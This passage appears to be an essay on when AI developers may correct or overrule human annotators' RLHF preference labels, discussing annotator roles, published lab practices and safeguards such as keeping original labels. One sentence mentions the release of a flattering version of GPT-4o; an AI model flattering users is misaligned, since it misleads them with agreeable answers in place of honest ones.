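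The annotator may be voting out of contempt for the party's supporters. The developer can check by showing her equally blunt jokes about her own party. If she likes those too, she has a taste for blunt jokes. If she likes only the ones about her opponents, her vote is partly an external preference. The same is true of a vote against the joke by someone who thinks other people should not read it. Sen and Williams describe a man who does not want to read a certain book and wants even more strongly that a certain woman not read it. A filter that removed the first kind of partisan vote but kept the second would favor one side.

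A company may still decide that its assistant should not tell crude political jokes, just as a newspaper may decline to print them. It can defend that as an editorial choice without faulting the annotator. It could also let users set the tone. Movva and colleagues recommend personalising low-risk features such as formatting, but not political views, to avoid echo chambers. Bluntness in political jokes is hard to classify as one or the other, but a setting that made jokes about every party equally blunt would be a matter of style.

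## Who is entitled to change a label

A company that keeps crude jokes out of its assistant can defend this as an editorial choice, but it can't then attribute the choice to its annotators. The role it hired them for determines what it may do with their labels. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three such roles. In the first, extension, annotators apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. In the second, they provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. In the third, they have the authority to help decide how the model should behave, because they represent the public. A vote for the long bread answer could belong to any of these roles, and changing it means something different in each.

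### A correction, a weighing of evidence or an altered ballot

Under extension, the annotator's task is to answer as the designers would. If they told her to prefer concise answers and she chose the 180-word one, she misapplied their instructions, and changing her label is routine. Coyne holds that the designers then have no reason not to overrule her. The changed label correctly records the company's policy, but it is no longer evidence of what readers like.

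Coyne allows that the designers may want to follow some other standard, such as readers' taste. A designer with that aim can't overrule the annotator just because the designer dislikes summaries. Developers who say they train on human preferences have usually committed themselves to such a standard.

When annotators give evidence about a fact, the designer has to weigh their judgement against his own. Suppose he is right about medicine doses 80% of the time and each annotator is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent and both answers seemed equally likely at first, a person who is right with probability $p$ adds $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ to the log-odds of the answer they choose. This is 1.39 for the designer and 0.85 for each annotator. He should therefore overrule a single annotator who disagrees with him. If three annotators agree on the other answer, their total of 2.54 exceeds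 his 1.39, and they are right with a probability of about 76%. But if all three relied on the same false paragraph, their agreement is little more evidence than one annotator's answer, and he is probably right.

When labels are used as evidence of a community's views, a designer's own reaction to a lyric doesn't show that an annotator was wrong to say it offended her, because she was reporting her reaction. He can still correct for an unrepresentative sample. Suppose 80 young people and 20 older people judge the lyric, in a community where the two groups are equally large. If 24 of the young people and 16 of the older people find it offensive, the raw figure is 40%. Weighting the groups equally raises it to 55%, which reverses the majority without changing anyone's answer.

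If a panel of annotators has authority, designers have a reason to follow its choices even when they think those choices are bad, just as a vote in parliament binds members who opposed it. Coyne compares a panel like this to a "mini-legislature". Changing one of its labels is like altering a ballot. The designers could still set limits beforehand, ask for a second vote or veto the result openly.

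Discounting a preference in the training objective is also like requiring a large majority in a vote. If the designer treats $\theta$ units of the annotators' preference for length as bias, training favours the long answer only when it gets more than a share $\sigma(\theta)$ of the votes. That share is 73% at $\theta = 1$ and 88% at $\theta = 2$. Parliaments require large majorities for some decisions, but their members know the rule before they vote.

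### OpenAI and Anthropic in 2022

Coyne classifies InstructGPT as a case of extension. He quotes Ouyang and colleagues, who wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". He also points to how they chose annotators. Applicants ranked sample responses and flagged sensitive text, and the researchers used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cutoff.

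The cutoff determined who joined the team and did not change any labels. But hiring people who already agree with the researchers can have much the same effect as changing labels, and it leaves no altered records to find.

The paper is a less clear case of extension than the quotation suggests. Ouyang and colleagues list the annotators' preferences first, the researchers' second, and then those of the customers who supplied the prompts. They note that these customers came from a waitlist that started with OpenAI employees, and say they do not claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences.

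Their instructions still gave annotators less freedom to follow their own taste than the word "preference" suggests. In the final evaluations, they told annotators that helpful answers are not overly long and do not repeat information from the question. Choosing the long bread answer, which restates the question, would have broken that rule. The priorities also changed during the project. Annotators put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same person could therefore correctly choose different answers at different stages without changing her mind about either answer.

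In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. They selected workers by checking the quality of their writing, and banned only a small number for very poor data. When they later compared labels, the crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. If the researchers had replaced every label they disagreed with, they would have changed more than a third of the labels.

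Coyne reads this as the evidence model, because Bai and colleagues hoped that diverse data and "the wisdom of the crowd" would work as well as a smaller, more heavily filtered dataset. They still influenced the result by telling workers that lying isn't helpful and by leaving out comparisons in which the worker expressed only the weakest preference.

### What laboratories publish now

Newer documents contain less detail about annotators than these two papers do. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) examined public documents on six families of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, up to GPT-5 and Claude 4. Most of what he learned about human labels came from the early papers. For Gemma, Google's family of open models, he found nothing on how the company chose annotators or whether it filtered their preferences. For Llama 4, Meta mentioned classifiers that select "high-quality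 prompts and responses" but did not say how it judged quality. In half the cases, he found no statement of who had chosen the objectives. An outsider cannot tell from such documents whether a developer changed its annotators' labels.

Companies now publish more about the principles they train towards, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the document gives the public something definite to criticise and helps people tell whether a behaviour is intended. Anyone at the company can propose a change, staff from several departments approve the final text, and the public can comment. OpenAI deliberately leaves out the details of training, so readers can learn that the company wants concise answers but not how many labels it discounted to get them.

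*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes "Anthropic's intentions" for its model's values and behaviour. In January 2026 Anthropic explained that Claude uses this text to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. A model makes these rankings by applying the company's principles, so nobody overrules an annotator. Coyne sees a mixture of roles in such methods, since the designers write the principles but the model interprets words such as "harmful" partly from how people used them in its training text.

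OpenAI has also compared its principles, set out in the Model Spec, with public opinion in *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked sets of four responses to prompts on which reasonable people might differ. A model then ranked the same responses by the Model Spec. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time, though OpenAI warns that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the principles. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

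OpenAI adopted some of the changes the rankings suggested, deferred others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. Its reviewers considered risks that the participants had not judged, such as large-scale political manipulation. OpenAI therefore treated the rankings as evidence and kept the authority to decide. It was open about this and published the rankings, so readers can see where it departed from them.

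### Claiming authority for corrected data

Coyne describes three ways developers go wrong by mixing annotators' roles, including self-defeat and fragmentation. In self-defeat, parts of the process work against each other, as when a developer who wants to learn a community's standards dismisses annotators for disagreeing with the designers. In fragmentation, vague instructions lead annotators to play different roles. If they are told only to check that responses are "harmless", one may apply company policy, another her own conscience and a third what she thinks most people believe. Averaging their labels then combines answers to three different questions.

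The third, misattribution, matters most for corrected labels. It occurs when a developer's public account of its annotators does not match what it did with their labels. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators choose the long bread answer, and the developer reverses 20 of those labels because it regards them as biased. The record now has 60 votes for the short answer. If the developer announces that most people prefer concise answers, it is presenting its own decision as the annotators' preference. A developer would do the same if, for safety reasons, it reversed votes against refusals and then reported that users like refusals.

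Coyne connects this to "agency laundering", a term from earlier work on technology and responsibility. When a user complains that an answer left out something important, the developer can reply that people asked for short answers. This shifts blame to annotators who voted for the opposite. Chalkidis found a milder form in the documents he examined. Developers tend to treat annotators' choices as the source of the model's values, even though the developers' own guidelines and training shape those choices.

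### Style, offence, facts and politics

No single role suits every label, so Coyne recommends collecting judgements on each question separately and choosing a role for each question. The first two columns of the table give his examples. The last column shows what each role implies for a label that a developer wants to change.

| Question | Role of the annotator | What the developer may do |
|---|---|---|
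| Style: should the model sound excited or neutral? | Extension, perhaps with evidence about customers' tastes | Apply its own standard |
| Offensiveness: may the model repeat offensive words from popular songs? | Evidence about the community's views | Correct the sample, but leave each answer alone |
| Factual accuracy: is this dose of medicine right? | Evidence about a fact | Overrule the label if it has better evidence |
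| Political controversy: should the model say who won the 2020 US election, or decline? | Authority | Leave the decision to a representative panel |

On style, Coyne argues that developers need no one's permission to choose their product's tone, because they own the product and have a reputation at stake. This would let a developer set aside the vote for the long bread answer. But readers also have a stake in style, because they have to read the answers. OpenAI treats tone, depth and format as defaults that users can change. A reader who likes closing summaries loses little from a concise default if the model can still write them well after training when she asks.

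To label whether a text is offensive, a developer has to choose which community's judgments to use. Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to members of a minority when a text particularly affects them. Whether their reactions should count for more is a moral question that a survey can't settle. A developer that gives them more weight should report the weights with the result.

Designers sometimes know more than their annotators about factual accuracy, although Coyne assumes they don't. Bai and colleagues did not expect their crowdworkers to check facts, and found that the workers often preferred responses with broken web links. Anyone who clicked the links would have better evidence than those votes provided. But a designer without medical training should be slow to change a pharmacist's label about a dose.

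In the election example, a panel might have authority over whether the model comments on elections, but it cannot decide who won. If most of its members voted for the model to name the loser as the winner, the developer should reject that answer as false. Even a vote for silence could let a majority suppress a fact it dislikes. Coyne accepts that authority has limits, and a developer that relies on a panel should publish those limits before anyone votes.

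### Can crowdworkers hold authority?

Coyne thinks a lone annotator has no authority over a model. A group might have some authority if it is a random or representative sample of the public and the developer agrees to accept its decisions. Developers rarely meet either condition. About 20 crowdworkers produced roughly 80% of Anthropic's data in 2022, and they came mainly from a pool of workers in the United States. OpenAI's 40 contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. Both companies kept control over how to use the labels.

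Even a larger and better sample of annotators would not have the authority to decide for users. A polling company's sample resembles the electorate but can't pass laws. Coyne cites philosophers who favour choosing legislators by lot, but those legislators would know that they were deciding for other people and would have time to hear arguments. An annotator paid to pick the better answer may not know that her choice will affect anyone. The developer's consent isn't enough either, because it is the users who have to live with the decision.

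*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) suggests better ways to choose a panel, drawing on social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. Developers could use the methods that select citizens' assemblies, let the people affected elect representatives, or let them delegate their say to someone they trust.

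Most annotators lack decision-making authority, so a developer who changes their labels seldom overrides a legitimate decision. The developer may still be discarding good evidence or misreporting what the annotators chose. Users, however, do have authority over how a model writes to them. If a user asks for long answers with a summary, a developer who overrides the request because most people overrate length is disregarding a decision that was the user's to make.

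### Responsibility for the result

One argument for letting developers overrule labels more often is that they have to answer for the harm their models cause, so it seems unfair to bind them to other people's choices. Coyne notes that extension keeps responsibility with the developer, while evidence and authority spread it, which risks leaving nobody responsible.

A developer that follows its annotators is still responsible for that choice, because it wrote the instructions, hired the people, combined their votes and released the model. OpenAI was responsible for releasing the flattering version of GPT-4o even though users in the trial seemed to like it. A developer can take this responsibility without changing the annotators' labels, just as a hospital that acts on a consultant's advice can take responsibility for the treatment without rewriting the consultant's report.

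Developers are responsible for their models, so they have a strong reason to stop dangerous outputs, but they can do that with an output filter and leave the labels unchanged. They are also answerable for corrections that go wrong, such as a length penalty that makes a model less accurate. Outsiders need to know what the annotators originally chose to hold developers to account, which is a reason not to change labels silently.

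### Three questions about corrections

People's survey answers don't always reflect settled preferences. For example, people can become indecisive when choosing which patient should receive a kidney. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether designers should correct for such effects, and raise three doubts.

They first ask whether the "true" values that a correction is meant to recover exist. The annotator who wanted accuracy but believed a false statement about starch does have such values, but someone torn between two patients may have no hidden answer to recover. A designer who treats that person's hesitation as random error records a firm preference when the person faced a hard moral choice.

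A correction may also remove valuable information, and this loss can easily go unnoticed, as an OpenAI dataset shows. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) built the dataset, *CoVal*, by having participants rate and write criteria for good responses to contested prompts. They released a full version, with about 15 criteria per prompt, and a core version, with at most four that are popular and compatible with one another. On a question about polygyny in rural Senegal, the full version includes requests both to leave out religious commentary and to explain the Islamic context, but the core version includes neither.

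Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among participants. Yet it matched the crowd's ranking of new responses on 76% of comparisons, and the full version did so on 75%. A developer who tested only agreement with the crowd would conclude that the pruning had done no harm. The test can't detect the loss of minority views because the crowd's ranking is an average in which those views already count for little.

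Conitzer and colleagues also ask whether someone could abuse corrections to remove inconvenient feedback. A developer could do this without saying anything false about any particular label. Suppose 52 of 100 annotators prefer answer A and 48 prefer B. Dropping those who answered too quickly leaves 41 votes for A and 43 for B, while dropping those who contradicted themselves leaves 46 for A and 38 for B. Both filters are defensible, so a developer that looks at the results first can choose the filter that favors the answer it wants. It may do this without meaning to, by looking harder for flaws in the votes it finds surprising.

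### Making corrections open to challenge

The simplest safeguard is to keep the original labels. A corrected dataset can store the annotator's choice, the corrected value, the reason for the change and the name of whoever made it. Readers can then see that the correction is the company's judgement, not the annotator's. The two versions of *CoVal* come close to this because anyone can compare the core with the fuller set. But even the full version omits criteria that language models had classified as unclear, irrelevant or too subjective, so a reader of that file alone cannot check whether sincere opinions were removed along with entries such as "+1".

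Developers should also state their anchor, since they can't tell from votes how much of a shared preference is bias. For the bread answers, a developer might write, "We treat our annotators' whole preference for length as bias and keep answers about as long as they were before this training." Readers can then dispute that choice, which they couldn't do if it were recorded only as a value of $\theta$ in a private configuration file.

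Publishing the effects of a correction would show who gains and loses from it. A useful report would give the share of labels that changed, the number of majority verdicts that flipped, and the results for different groups of annotators. Even a filter that sounds technical can change verdicts. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm flipped for more than a tenth of the prompts.

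The people affected also need a way to object. Annotators could see which of their labels the developer changed and explain their choices. Users could report corrections that make answers worse. Someone outside the team that made the correction should hear these objections. Bai and colleagues proposed that an independent organisation with ethical, legal and cultural expertise create preference data for AI and involve a wider group of people in its decisions. OpenAI admits that it did not check its final proposals with the participants whose rankings had prompted them, which would have been an obvious first step.

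Openness has two drawbacks. Labels can reveal private information, especially when they come from users' conversations, and annotators who know the rule may exaggerate to defeat it. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which one person would honestly rate a response 3 out of 10 and two others rate it 6. The average is 5, but the first person can lower it to 4 by reporting 0. The median is 6 either way, so a developer that uses medians removes the incentive to exaggerate and doesn't have to guess which ratings were dishonest.

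For corrections that lack such a remedy, a developer could fix the rule before collecting labels, give it to an outside body, and publish it afterwards. Annotators then could not tailor their answers to the rule, and the developer could not change it after seeing the labels. This secrecy would suit annotators whose role is to provide evidence. A panel with authority has a stronger claim to know the rule in advance, because its members would otherwise be voting without knowing how many votes a proposal needs to pass.
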